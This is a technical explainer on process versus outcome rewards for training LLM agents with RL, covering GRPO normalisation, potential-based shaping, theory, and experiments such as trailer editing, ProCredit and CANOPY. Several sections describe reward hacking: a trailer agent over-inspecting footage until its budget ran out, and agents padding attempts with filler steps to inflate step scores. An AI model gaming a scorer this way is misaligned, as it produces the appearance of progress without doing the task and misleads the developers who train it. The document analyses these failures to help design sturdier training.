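Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) add the outcome and the step scores in the opposite order in *RLAnything*, a system that trains the policy, the judge and the set of tasks together. The reward for a step is

Rₜ = O + (λ / m) · (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₘ)

where O is +1 for success and −1 for failure, and each of the judge's m votes v is +1 or −1. In the experiments λ is 1 and m is 3. The algorithm then normalises the rewards across rollouts at the same step number. Before normalisation, a unanimous vote can cancel the outcome but can't reverse it. A praised step in a failed attempt gets 0, and so does a condemned step in a successful one.

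If the judge votes unanimously on the four authentication steps, their rewards are 2, 0, −2 and −2. Normalising with the sample standard deviation gives about +1.31, +0.26, −0.78 and −0.78, so the normalised reward for B's authentication step is now positive.

The order of operations matters even more when all rollouts fail. The rewards are then 0, 0, −2 and −2, which normalise to +0.87, +0.87, −0.87 and −0.87. Changing λ makes no difference here, because it multiplies both the rewards' distances from their mean and their standard deviation by the same factor. A developer who distrusts the judge and lowers λ from 1 to 0.1 will therefore reduce the judge's influence in mixed groups, but not in groups without a success. Zhao, Cao and Hu's formula normalises the two parts separately, so lowering λ limits the judge's influence in every group.

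Wang and colleagues also use Rₜ to train the judge, whose reward for each vote is Rₜ · v. With λ at 1, Rₜ is never positive in a failed attempt, so when the votes on a step are split, training favours the negative ones. In a successful attempt, it favours the positive ones. A good step can appear in either kind of attempt, so over many attempts the judge learns how often such steps lead to success. Wang and colleagues intend this, because they want votes to reflect a step's effect on the outcome as well as its correctness. The judge's accuracy on step correctness also rose, from 86.0% to 88.7% on computer-use tasks and from 47.0% to 52.4% in ALFWorld.

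### Reducing many scores to one

Some methods need a single number for the whole trajectory, for example to rank attempts or to add to the outcome label. This number can be the sum, average or minimum of the step scores, or the last score. The table applies each rule to rollout A with four scores of 0.9, to a longer version of A with two unnecessary lookups scored 0.5, and to rollout B with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.7.

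| Attempt | Sum | Average | Minimum | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.6 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A with two unnecessary lookups | 4.6 | 0.77 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B | 2.6 | 0.65 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

When step scores are positive, their sum grows with the number of steps, so a padded version of an attempt scores higher than the efficient one. Li and Shi, citing work by Cheng and colleagues, report that summing process rewards often causes training to collapse. Averaging the scores removes the direct reward for length but dilutes serious mistakes. In a 40-step attempt, one score of 0.1 among 39 scores of 0.9 lowers the average only from 0.9 to 0.88.

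Using the minimum step score penalizes a serious mistake regardless of the trajectory's length. But it also penalizes an agent that mistypes an order number and then corrects it, and a single wrong judgment by the scorer can decide the result. Using the last score works well if the scorer rates the state of the whole task after each step, since the final rating then takes the earlier steps into account. If the scorer grades only the latest action, an agent that issues a wrong refund can still score well by ending with a polite confirmation.

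### When step scores add information

Whichever rule the developer chooses, the resulting number helps only if it differs between rollouts. Li and Shi analyse a reward R = O + λS, where O is the outcome label and S is a single process score for the attempt. A rollout's distance from the group mean is then

R − R̄ = (O − Ō) + λ(S − S̄)

Squaring this and averaging over the group gives

Var(R) = Var(O) + λ² · Var(S) + 2λ · Cov(O, S)

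The variance, Var, measures how much a quantity differs between rollouts. The covariance, Cov, is positive if successful rollouts tend to have higher process scores and negative if they tend to have lower ones.

If the process scores for the four refund attempts are 1, 1, 0 and 0 and λ is 0.5, the terms are 0.25, 0.083 and 0.167, which add up to 0.5. If all four attempts fail, O is constant, so its variance and the covariance are zero and only λ² · Var(S) remains. The policy can then learn from the group only if S varies.

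S varies only if the rollouts differ in something the scorer measures. Li and Shi call this condition *reachability*. A reward for partial progress has no effect if no rollout makes any, as in their software-repair experiments, where no early rollout passed any of the hidden tests. They recommend measuring Var(S) on a few rollouts before training. Penalties for forbidden actions usually meet the condition more easily, because an untrained policy takes such actions in some rollouts but not others.

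Variation is necessary but not sufficient for useful learning, because random scores also vary and push the policy in random directions. The covariance can even remove information that the outcome label provided. If A succeeds and gets a process score of 0 while the three failures each get 1, then with λ at 1 every reward is 1. With no variance in the group, the update doesn't reinforce the only correct refund. Li and Shi therefore require a progress reward to rise as the agent gets closer to solving the task.

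GRPO's division by the standard deviation also means that more variance doesn't produce a stronger update. The squared advantages in a group of G rollouts add up to G − 1 unless all rewards are equal. When all outcomes are the same, a tiny difference in S can therefore produce a full-sized update. This applies whether every rollout in the group succeeds or every one fails. Late in training, when a policy solves a task every time, the process scores alone determine what it learns from that task.

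### Shaping rewards with a potential

Extra rewards for progress can change which behaviour is best overall. In the classic case, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the reward on every lap.

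Klassen (2016) illustrates the problem in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides. An agent loses 1 point per move and earns 100 for reaching the goal, and a designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal. Moving forward and then back earns (−1 + 3) − 1 = +1. Without a time limit, repeating this for long enough earns more than reaching the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) give a general solution in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and adds the following reward when an action leads from s to s′:

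F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which reduces the value of later rewards. If γ = 1 (no discounting) and each position in Klassen's example has a potential 3 points higher than the one before it, moving forward earns 3 extra points and moving back loses 3. Going back and forth now loses 2 points each time.

The extra rewards cancel along any path. For three steps without discounting, they add up to

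[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

If Φ is zero at the end of every attempt, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did in between. All attempts from the same starting state gain or lose the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. In each state, shaping also lowers the long-run value of every action by Φ(s), so the best action stays the same. Ng and colleagues prove that shaping preserves the best policy for any potential, with or without discounting. They also prove that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment.

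This guarantee limits what shaping can do for GRPO. If an algorithm adds up the shaping rewards of each rollout, all rollouts of the same task get the same total. Var(S) is then zero, so a group of failures still provides no learning signal. Crediting each action with all the shaping rewards from that point on doesn't help either, because those rewards add up to −Φ(s), which depends on the state before the action rather than on the action.

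The progress rewards that Li and Shi use do distinguish between failures, because a failed attempt keeps the credit for the subgoals it completed. This breaks the theorem's condition that the potential return to zero, so the theorem doesn't cover these rewards, although Li and Shi discuss them as one option among safe kinds of shaping. An agent could therefore learn to prefer a method that reliably completes most subgoals over one that completes the whole task more often.

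Potential-based shaping is more useful for algorithms that store an estimate of each action's value and revise it after every step, because a good potential works like a good initial estimate. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that such an algorithm makes the same updates as one that gets no shaping rewards but starts with the potentials added to its estimates.

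Tampering with the potential Φ can't change which policy is optimal, because the theorem holds for any Φ. By the same equivalence, a tampered potential acts like a bad initial guess, which enough further experience can correct. That may take a great deal of experience, though, and a developer who stops training early may end up with a poor policy.

This protection depends on the attacker changing only the potential. If an attacker changes the reward for a single step, no later reward cancels the change. An LLM judge can cause a similar problem by accident. Suppose it rates the state after authentication at 0.6 when calculating the reward for entering it, but at 0.4 when calculating the reward for leaving it. The agent keeps the difference of 0.2. Storing the first rating and reusing it prevents this. The final rating also has to be fixed at zero. Otherwise, the total reward depends on how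 the judge rates the finished transcript, and anyone who can influence that rating can change the total.

Normalising the rewards at each step removes the guarantee even if the potential is sound. Suppose an agent can start a refund request by reading the refund policy, which leads to a state with potential 1, or by opening the order, which leads to a state with potential 0. It gives the right refund 40% of the time if it reads the refund policy first and 60% of the time if it opens the order first. Each attempt ends one step later with potential 0. Before normalisation, the shaping rewards are +1 and −1 for reading the refund policy first, and 0 and 0 for opening the order first. Both pairs add up to 0, so opening the order is still the better choice.

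Suppose half of a large group starts by reading the refund policy and the other half by opening the order. The outcome labels have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the average outcome advantage is −0.2 for reading the policy and +0.2 for opening the order. The shaping rewards at the first step normalise to +1 and −1 respectively. With λ = 0.5, the combined advantages are +0.3 for reading the policy and −0.3 for opening the order, so the update favours the worse choice. The −1 that should have cancelled the bonus applies to the second step's tokens and has no effect on the first step.

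Summing all later shaping rewards before the comparison would restore the cancellation. Dividing each step's rewards by their standard deviation before summing would break it again whenever the standard deviation differs between steps. The formulas of Zhao, Cao and Hu and of Wang and colleagues give each step only its own score and normalise at each step number, so the theorem's guarantee would not hold for them even if their judges' scores were exact differences in potential.

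## Whether step scores improve learning

Step scores change the policy's updates but do not necessarily improve the policy. Theorists have calculated how many attempts a learner needs with each kind of feedback, and several teams have trained the same model with and without step scores.

### When outcomes are enough in theory

A score for every step carries more information than a single outcome label. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that a learner given only outcome labels still does not need vastly more attempts, provided that its data cover the relevant behaviour well enough.

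One study compares two learners that work from a fixed collection of recorded attempts. One gets the true reward of each step, and the other gets only the total for each attempt. The second learner can still work out step rewards by comparing attempts. If an attempt with steps X and Y totals 0.7 and one with steps X and Z totals 0.5, then Y is worth 0.2 more than Z. In general, the learner searches a set of candidate reward functions for the one whose step rewards come closest to adding up to the recorded totals. It then uses that function to fill in the missing step rewards, which lets it run any algorithm that needs them.

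The theorem limits the error of this method. With probability 1 − δ, for every policy π,

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ constant × H^(3/2) × √( C · ln(|R| / δ) / N )

Here J(π) is the policy's true average total reward, and Ĵ(π) is the estimate based on the fitted step rewards. H is the number of steps in an attempt, N is the number of recorded attempts, and |R| is the number of candidate reward functions. To keep the error constant, N has to grow with H³, so doubling the length of the attempts could require eight times as many of them, which a developer may find expensive. Because the required data grow as a power of the number of steps rather than exponentially, Jia and colleagues describe outcome supervision as no harder than process supervision "up to polynomial factors in horizon".

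The remaining quantity, C, measures coverage. For each state and action, we take the probability that π reaches that state and takes that action, and divide it by the same probability for the policy that recorded the data. C is the largest of these ratios. Suppose an attempt has 20 steps with two possible actions each, the recording policy chose at random, and π always takes the first action. If the state is just the step number, every ratio is 1 / 0.5 = 2, so C is 2. The ratio for the whole trajectory is 2²⁰, or about a million. Before this theorem, researchers generally expected outcome supervision to depend on the whole-trajectory ratio.

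For a language-model agent, C may not be small. The agent chooses each action based on its entire record so far, so two attempts with different histories are in different states. The state and action at step 20 then identify the whole trajectory, and C is a million too. C stays small only if many histories can count as the same state, such as all those in which the agent has authenticated the right customer and hasn't yet moved any money. When C is a million, the theorem no longer guarantees that outcome rewards are nearly as good as step rewards with a realistic amount of data. This doesn't prove that step rewards are better, because poor coverage also hurts a learner that gets them.

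GRPO also doesn't perform the regression used in the proof, so step scores could help it even where the theorem holds, by compensating for a weakness of the algorithm. Jia and colleagues suspect that most of the gaps seen in experiments come from the algorithms rather than from a lack of information in the outcomes.

A further result is that when step scores come from sampled continuations, the amount by which a step raises or lowers the chance of success is a sound reward, whichever policy writes the continuations. Rewarding the chance of success itself can lead to a worse policy. For instance, an agent with a 75% chance of success could collect 0.75 for every lookup that leaves that chance unchanged, while a reward based on the change would give it nothing for those lookups.

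### When step labels save examples

Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, claims that step labels do have an advantage, and that its size depends on the number of steps. Guo's learner has to produce a verifier, which reads a chain of n reasoning steps and decides whether the chain reaches the right answer. If T_out is the number of examples it needs with outcome labels and T_proc the number it needs with step labels, the claimed ratio is

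T_out / T_proc = Θ(n / ln n)

where Θ means that the two sides grow in proportion. The ratio is about 6.7 for a chain of 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. The argument is that a wrong answer does not reveal which of the n steps caused it, so the learner has to search for the faulty step across many examples. This requires what Guo calls *chain non-redundancy*, meaning that different models can reach the same answers by different reasoning. Without it, the steps contain nothing that the answers don't already reveal, and the advantage disappears.

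Guo tested the n / ln n formula on competition mathematics problems whose solutions average 14.3 steps. The formula predicts a ratio of 5.4, or 4.1 after allowing for mistakes in the step labels, and the measured ratio was 4.8. That is a good match, but the formula's mathematical basis is weaker. According to the theorem, the error with T examples is at most d·n·ln(T/n)/T for step labels and at least d·n·ln(T)/T for outcome labels, where d measures how complex the models are. For large T these bounds are almost equal, so their ratio is close to 1, not n / ln n. The formula is therefore best treated as a claim supported by one measurement.

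Even if Guo's result is correct, it doesn't contradict Jia and colleagues' result. As Guo points out, n / ln n grows more slowly than n, so a gap of this size fits within their polynomial factors. Also, Jia and colleagues' learner produces a policy, while Guo's produces a verifier. Guo argues that the same saving applies to reinforcement learning with step scores, but the experiment measured only verifiers.

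*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) describes a setting in which the gap grows exponentially, because each later step weakens the effect of an earlier good or bad step on the outcome. Suppose this effect starts with a strength of 0.2 and each step preserves 85% of it, so that 0.2 × 0.85ᵏ remains after k more steps. With 10,000 attempts, a learner can detect the effect only while 10,000 × 0.2 × 0.85ᵏ stays above about 1, which gives a limit of 47 steps. Ten times as many attempts would extend the limit by only 14 steps. If each step preserved 90% instead, the limit with 10,000 attempts would be 72 steps.

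This is compatible with the theorem of Jia and colleagues. Their bound still holds, but it becomes too large to be useful because, as Emadi notes, the coverage number C grows exponentially with the number of steps in such processes.

An agent's task may resemble either setting, depending on whether early mistakes show up in the outcome. In rollout D of the kettle request, the agent authenticated the wrong customer. That mistake almost always leads to a wrong refund, so the outcome reveals it no matter how many steps follow. In rollout C, the agent searched by name alone, which usually finds the right customer, so outcomes provide little evidence about that choice. Step labels should add most for early choices like the one in C, whose effects are real but rarely visible in the outcome.

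Learners can also benefit from seeing correct intermediate steps, which is different from receiving scores for their own steps. In problems without randomness, the number of examples a learner needs does not depend on the length of the chain of steps if it sees every step, but can grow in proportion to the length if it sees only the final result. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) proves that no such general comparison holds when the steps involve chance. For some of these problems, the advantage of seeing every step exceeds any fixed multiple of the chain's length.

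### Comparisons that change more than the feedback

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared training on final-answer feedback with training on step-by-step feedback, using grade-school word problems. The two led to about the same number of wrong answers, but final-answer feedback needed less labelling. Step-by-step feedback, or a reward model that imitated it, was more useful for preventing solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. In the study's best-known figures, such faulty reasoning fell from 14.0% to 3.4% of correctly answered problems, and wrong final answers fell from 16.8% to 12.7%. Both figures compare the best earlier results with the team's best systems, which differed in several ways, so neither measures the effect of replacing final-answer feedback with step-by-step feedback.

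In 2023, Lightman and colleagues used two reward models to choose among 1,860 solutions that the same language model had written for each competition problem. The process reward model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, and a reward model trained on outcomes did so for 72.4%. The team didn't use either reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the experiment doesn't measure what a policy learns from step scores.

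Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Process vs. Outcome Reward*, moved the question to agents that search for documents before they answer. Their method, ReasonRAG, scores three kinds of step: writing a search query, extracting evidence and writing the answer. GPT-4o first explores a tree of possible steps for each question. The score of a partial attempt is then the average over k continuations of

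v × α^(number of steps)

where v, between 0 and 1, measures how well the final answer matches the recorded one, and α is at most 1. If α were 0.9, a correct answer after three steps would be worth 0.73 and one after five steps 0.59, so the score favours short routes. Wherever two possible next steps from the same point had clearly different scores, they formed a training pair. The 13,289 pairs came from 4,603 questions. A 7-billion-parameter model then learned to make the better step in each pair more probable.

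ReasonRAG outperformed Search-R1, an agent trained on outcome rewards, on five question-answering benchmarks. Zhang, Li and colleagues emphasise that ReasonRAG used about 5,000 training questions, while Search-R1 used 90,000. But ReasonRAG's tree search tried many continuations for each question, so its training took more work than the question count suggests. ReasonRAG also learned from steps written by GPT-4o, whereas Search-R1 learned from its own attempts, and the stronger teacher could explain much of the difference. Isolating the effect of step scores would require training a second model on the same GPT-4o attempts using only their outcomes.

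Like the regression of Jia and colleagues, ReasonRAG extracts step-level information from outcomes. Its step scores come entirely from final answers, and computing them requires generating extra continuations.

### Editing film trailers

Zhao, Cao and Hu varied how they assigned credit and kept the base model, the tasks and the number of updates the same. They trained their trailer-editing agent, Qwen3.5-9B (an open model with 9 billion parameters), for 50 updates on 716 tasks from 43 films and tested it on 81 tasks from six other films.

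The four types of task follow the stages of an editor's work. In Content Selection, the agent chooses shots. In Narrative Sequencing, it puts shots in order, and in Rough Cut it decides where each shot starts and ends. In Fine Cut, it adds sound and transitions and renders the result. The untrained model averaged 87 turns on Fine Cut and between 15 and 22 on each of the other types.

The outcome is a score between 0 and 1, so even an agent trained only on outcomes gets credit for partial success. For Content Selection and Narrative Sequencing, a program calculates this score by comparing the agent's work with the released trailer. An LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, contributes 60% of the score for Rough Cut and all of it for Fine Cut. The step scores come from a different model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

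One training run used only outcomes. A second added step scores with a process-reward weight λ of 0.5 throughout. A third kept λ at 0.5 for the first 20 updates and reduced it to zero between updates 20 and 30, so the last 20 updates used only outcomes.

| Training | Content Selection | Narrative Sequencing | Rough Cut | Fine Cut | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 |
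| Outcome only | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 |
| Step scores, fixed λ | 0.482 | about 0.46 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 |
| Step scores, λ lowered to zero | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 |

(The 0.46 follows from the overall score, in which every task counts equally.)

Temporary step scores raised the overall result from 0.413 to 0.447. Fine Cut makes up about a third of the test tasks but accounts for almost nine-tenths of this improvement. Narrative Sequencing also improved, while Content Selection and Rough Cut got slightly worse.

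With a fixed weight, step scores hurt learning overall. After about update 30, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell, which is the typical pattern of reward hacking. The judge gave credit for inspecting the footage and for careful reasoning, and the policy learned to do more of both. It ended up making 166 tool calls per attempt and using up its budget before finishing in 44.1% of attempts, compared with 52 calls and 0.3% for the outcome-only policy. Its Content Selection score was 0.482, about what an agent would get by selecting every available shot (0.478).

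Lowering λ to zero cut the share of unfinished attempts to 6.2%. The policy still looked at about 130 frames per attempt, compared with 84 for the outcome-only policy, and it corrected itself more often. It seems to have learned useful habits from the early step scores, and the later outcome-only updates seem to have kept those habits from becoming excessive. However, Zhao, Cao and Hu chose the period from update 20 to update 30 after seeing when the fixed-weight run went wrong. On a new task, a developer would not know in advance when to lower λ.

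Why did Fine Cut benefit most? To find out, the researchers had the step judge label each turn of the untrained model as positive, neutral or negative. They then measured how evenly each attempt mixed good and bad turns:

mixing = 2 × min(n₊, n₋) / (n₊ + n₋)

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative turns. An attempt with six good turns and two bad ones scores 0.5, and an attempt whose turns are all good or all bad scores 0. The average was 0.651 for Fine Cut and between 0.297 and 0.390 for the other types. One advantage for the whole attempt fits the turns badly when good and bad ones are mixed. This explanation is plausible, although it relies on the same judge that supplied the step scores.

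The size of the gain is uncertain. Each score averages four evaluations of a trained model, which reduces the noise in testing but doesn't show how much the result would vary if the researchers repeated the training. The test included only 26 Fine Cut tasks. The same judge model graded Fine Cut in both training and testing, with no program to check its grades, so some of the improvement could come from edits that this judge scores higher but that aren't better.

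The study also tested an even finer signal, with a separate target for each token. The policy learned, without any reward, to match the token probabilities of a frozen copy of the original model that received extra information. When the extra information was the reference answer, the policy scored 0.277, about the same as before training. When it was a list of suggestions for each turn, the score fell to 0.044, and a third of attempts ended without the agent looking at any image. The second result in particular shows that finer feedback does not by itself guarantee better learning.

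### Crediting verified progress

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, avoid an LLM judge altogether. Many tasks for agents already come with a list of acceptance checks, which a program runs on the final state. ProCredit runs the same checks after every turn during training. Progress, Φ, is the share of checks that pass, and the reward for turn t is

rₜ = c · (Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁)

with c = 0.5 in the experiments. A turn that makes another check pass earns a positive reward, one that undoes earlier work earns a negative reward, and a lookup earns zero.

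In the paper's example, a user wants the wake-up alarm moved to 6:00 and the alarms named Gym and Work switched off, which makes three checks. Attempt A reads the list of alarms and stops. Attempt B moves the alarm and switches off Gym but forgets Work, and attempt C makes all three changes. Adding the outcome label to the progress rewards gives the three attempts scores of 0, 0.33 and 1.5. Normalising within the group turns these into −0.78, −0.35 and +1.13. GRPO with outcome labels would have given A and B the same score.

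ProCredit then adds a second term for each turn. This term is the outcome plus all progress rewards from that turn onwards, minus the average of that sum over all turns in the group. In attempt B, moving the alarm gets a combined advantage of −0.69, while the final turn, where the agent wrongly declares the task complete, gets −1.02. Both are negative because B did worse than C, but the update discourages the false declaration more. Reading the list of alarms gets the same −0.69 as the turn after it, so a lookup shares the credit for the progress that follows it.

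These rewards resemble potential-based shaping, except that the agent keeps the reward for its final progress. Ma and colleagues show that the best policies remain the best as long as the task is solvable, because a complete solution always scores higher than a partial one. If the best policy succeeds only some of the time, the ranking can change, as it can with Li and Shi's progress rewards. A policy that always passes 80% of the checks but never completes the task would score 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. A policy that completes the task a quarter of the time and otherwise passes no checks would average 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375.

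The main test was AppWorld, in which an agent operates simulated everyday apps. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes on 90 tasks, with three training runs for each method. The table shows the percentage of the 168 test tasks completed.

| Method | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion | 35 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, outcome only | 66.3 | 72.8 | 75.0 |
| GRPO with final progress added to the attempt's score | 65.4 | 74.8 | 76.4 |
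| Best of four outcome-only methods | 67.5 | 77.0 | 78.5 |
| ProCredit | 71.5 | 78.2 | 78.7 |

The method in the second row gives each attempt the same total score as ProCredit but spreads the credit evenly over the turns, and it does not reliably beat plain GRPO. The improvement therefore came from assigning progress to the turns that produced it, since knowing how far an attempt got was not enough on its own.

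ProCredit's lead over the best outcome-only method shrinks from 4.1 points for the smallest model to 0.2 for the largest. On a harder set of 417 tasks, some involving unfamiliar apps, the lead is 3.9 points for the smallest model and about one point for the others. Ma and colleagues attribute the smaller lead to larger models failing less often, so that outcome labels leave less information for progress to recover. In a second environment, ToolSandbox, ProCredit beats GRPO by 2.4 to 3.6 points at each size, but the test has only 21 tasks, so the difference is less than one task on average.

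Some algorithms discount later rewards, for example by 5% per turn. This seemingly minor setting had a larger effect than the type of credit. With the 5% discount, ProCredit's success rate fell by about 3, 10 and 13 points for the three model sizes. The discount gives early turns less credit when a successful attempt is long, so the policy learns to take fewer turns, even on difficult tasks that need more. A comparison between step scores and outcome labels can therefore favor either method if the experimenters overlook the discount.

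### More attempts instead of more scores

In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that outcome-only training looks weak on long tasks mainly because researchers sample too few attempts. Their training method, CANOPY, uses no step scores and samples 32 attempts at each task, whereas earlier work on AppWorld used eight or fewer. For a task that the policy solves 5% of the time, going from eight attempts to 32 raises the chance of seeing both successes and failures from 34% to 81%.

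The number of rollouts needed for a given chance τ of a mixed group is approximately

G ≥ ln(1 − τ) / ln(1 − p)

where p is the success rate. An 80% chance requires 32 rollouts at a success rate of 5%, 161 at 1% and more than 1,600 at 0.1%. The formula also assumes that rollouts succeed independently. Emadi's analysis suggests that it is optimistic for rollouts that resemble each other, because if their outcomes have a correlation of 0.1, even an unlimited number of them is worth no more than ten independent ones.

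The "drift less" half of the recipe keeps the policy from narrowing its behaviour during repeated training on the same tasks. The algorithm makes only one update per batch of rollouts, applies a small penalty for moving away from the original model, and gives every token the same weight regardless of the attempt's length.

Pu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on AppWorld's 90 training tasks. Its average success rate on the 168 standard test tasks rose from 22.8% to 79.5%, and reached 83.2% when they allowed it more turns and text at test time. In February 2026, a single run scored 86.9% and took first place on the public leaderboard. Similar training raised a 9-billion-parameter model from 31.3% to 47.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks. (In that experiment, an attempt that produced no usable patch scored −0.2 instead of 0.)

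To find out which ingredients mattered, they changed one at a time and retrained the AppWorld policy.

| Change to the recipe | Effect on success rate, in points |
|---|---|
| Two updates per batch instead of one | −17.4 |
| 8 rollouts per task instead of 32 | −16.4 |
| No penalty for moving away from the original model | −7.0 |
| Hardest training tasks removed | −6.0 |
| Each attempt's contribution averaged over its length | −5.4 |
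| Share of final tests passed instead of pass or fail | −1.8 |

Each row comes from one training run, so the small effects could be chance. The drop with eight rollouts could be due to fewer mixed groups, to the policy seeing a quarter as many attempts in total, or to both. Still, the results strongly suggest that an outcome-only baseline with small groups or repeated updates is too weak. A step-scoring method that beats such a baseline by five points may be correcting a problem that more rollouts would also correct.

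The last row doesn't test step scores, though it seems to count against finer feedback. The share of final tests passed is one number for the whole attempt. Ma and colleagues also got little from adding such a number, and found an improvement only when they credited progress to individual turns, which Pu and colleagues did not try. The two papers' results are therefore consistent, even though Ma and colleagues recommend step credit and Pu and colleagues argue that it is unnecessary. Their final success rates on AppWorld are close, but they used different models, so the rates don't show which method is better. A fair comparison would use the same model and the same total compute, with step scores for one policy and more rollouts for the other.

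### When to expect a gain

Length matters mainly because long attempts tend to mix good and bad steps. In the trailer study, the gain was largest on the longest tasks, which also had the most mixed attempts. But CANOPY succeeded with outcomes alone on AppWorld tasks, which can take dozens of turns. If the policy performs consistently well or badly on a long task, a step scorer has little to correct.

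The base success rate determines how much information the outcome labels leave out. When a policy succeeds in 5% of its attempts at a task, groups of 32 attempts usually include a success. In CANOPY, groups without any success disappeared within about ten updates. At a success rate of 0.1%, sampling enough rollouts to find a success becomes impractical for most agents, and step scores may be the only usable signal. The small agent that Zhang, Chen and colleagues studied for TRCA was closer to this second case, with no success in 85.6% of its early groups.

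Step scores can provide a learning signal in that situation only if they meet Li and Shi's reachability condition, which requires failed attempts to differ in measurable progress. In ProCredit's training, 54.9% of the groups without a success contained such differences for the 4-billion-parameter model, and 38.6% did for the 9-billion-parameter model. The policy learned nothing about progress from the remaining groups, even with step credit. The acceptance checks also need to be detailed enough. If a task has only one check, or all its checks start to pass on the last turn, every turn in an attempt gets the same credit and ProCredit becomes similar to ordinary GRPO. A refund task whose only check is the final $40 payment would have this problem, and adding a separate check for the customer's identity would help.

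The scorer's quality determines whether step scores guide the agent toward doing the task well. ProCredit's checks measure part of the task itself, and its advantage lasted throughout training without a decay schedule. The trailer study's judge rewarded activity that often accompanies good work, and its scores helped only when their influence was temporary.

A developer can check most of these conditions before training by sampling a few dozen attempts at each of several tasks. The developer can then estimate a rough success rate, see whether some failed attempts got further than others, and have a person compare some of the step scores with what the agent did. If most groups already contain both successes and failures, extra rollouts are the simpler choice because they add no new scorer for the policy to exploit.

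## How agents learn to exploit step scores

Zhao and colleagues trained a trailer-editing agent with a fixed process-reward weight. The agent often kept inspecting footage until its budget ran out, because its judge gave inspection high scores. Reinforcement learning tends to find such scoring errors without an outside attacker, as it did here, since the update is the same whether a rollout scores higher because it is better or because the scorer overrated it.

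Random errors, such as a judge sometimes overrating a lookup and sometimes underrating it, do limited harm because they largely cancel over many updates. But if the error is systematic, such as consistently overrating lookups, each update moves the policy further towards the overrated behaviour.

Scoring every step gives a judge more chances to make such errors. If the judge has an independent 5% chance of overrating each step, a four-step attempt has a 19% chance of containing at least one overrated step, and a 40-step attempt has an 87% chance. An outcome scorer with the same error rate would overrate 5% of attempts, regardless of length.

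Errors also accumulate when the algorithm adds up the scores. A judge that scores every step 0.05 too high adds 2 points to a 40-step attempt, twice the value of a success. Random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 per step would typically move the total by only about 1.3 (0.2 × √40), up or down.

### Filler steps

Suppose a judge gives 0.9 to each of the four necessary steps of the kettle refund and a low score of 0.1 each time the agent rereads the refund policy, which is harmless. The reward for an attempt is the outcome label plus half the sum of its step scores, so a correct refund without rereading earns 1 + 0.5 × 3.6 = 2.8. Each rereading adds 0.05, so 20 rereadings add 1, as much as the outcome label for a correct refund.

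Training starts to favour rereading the refund policy long before the agent does it 20 times. Suppose all four rollouts in a group issue the correct refund but reread the policy 0, 0, 1 and 3 times.

| Rereadings | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.80 | −0.71 |
| 0 | 2.80 | −0.71 |
| 1 | 2.85 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.95 | +1.41 |

The rewards differ by at most 0.15, but GRPO divides by their standard deviation of 0.071. The rollout with the most filler therefore gets almost the same advantage as the only correct refund in the first example (+1.5). Since all four outcomes are the same, lowering the weight of the step scores would again leave the advantages unchanged. In later groups, most rollouts will contain some rereading, and those with the most will again get the highest advantages.

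An agent can eventually learn to replace the work with filler. With a limit of 60 steps, an agent that reads the refund policy, authenticates the customer and then rereads the policy 58 times earns 0.5 × (1.8 + 5.8) = 3.8 without issuing the refund. An agent that issues the refund efficiently earns only 2.8.

*Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) uses a reward of this type but caps the bonus. An attempt earns +1 for success or −1 for failure, plus 0.1 for each turn with a valid tool call, up to a total bonus of 1. A failed attempt with the full bonus therefore scores 0, which is still less than the +1 for a success with no bonus.

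Filler can be profitable even when the algorithm averages the step scores. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, give the exact condition. If m filler steps join k original steps, the average changes by

m / (k + m) × (average score of the filler − average score of the original steps)

so filler helps only if it scores above the attempt's existing average. Suppose a more generous judge scores rereading at 0.8. Adding four rereadings to rollout A, with its average of 0.90, lowers the average to 0.85. Adding them to rollout B, which issued the wrong refund and averages 0.65, raises it to 0.73. Averaging therefore makes filler most attractive in bad attempts.

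Shihab and colleagues tested this weakness in five process reward models by adding redundant restatements and checks to math solutions without changing the answers. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM was the most susceptible, and its score rose by more than 10% for 47.6% of the solutions. The researchers didn't train a policy, so the test shows that filler can raise scores but not how quickly a policy would learn to use it.

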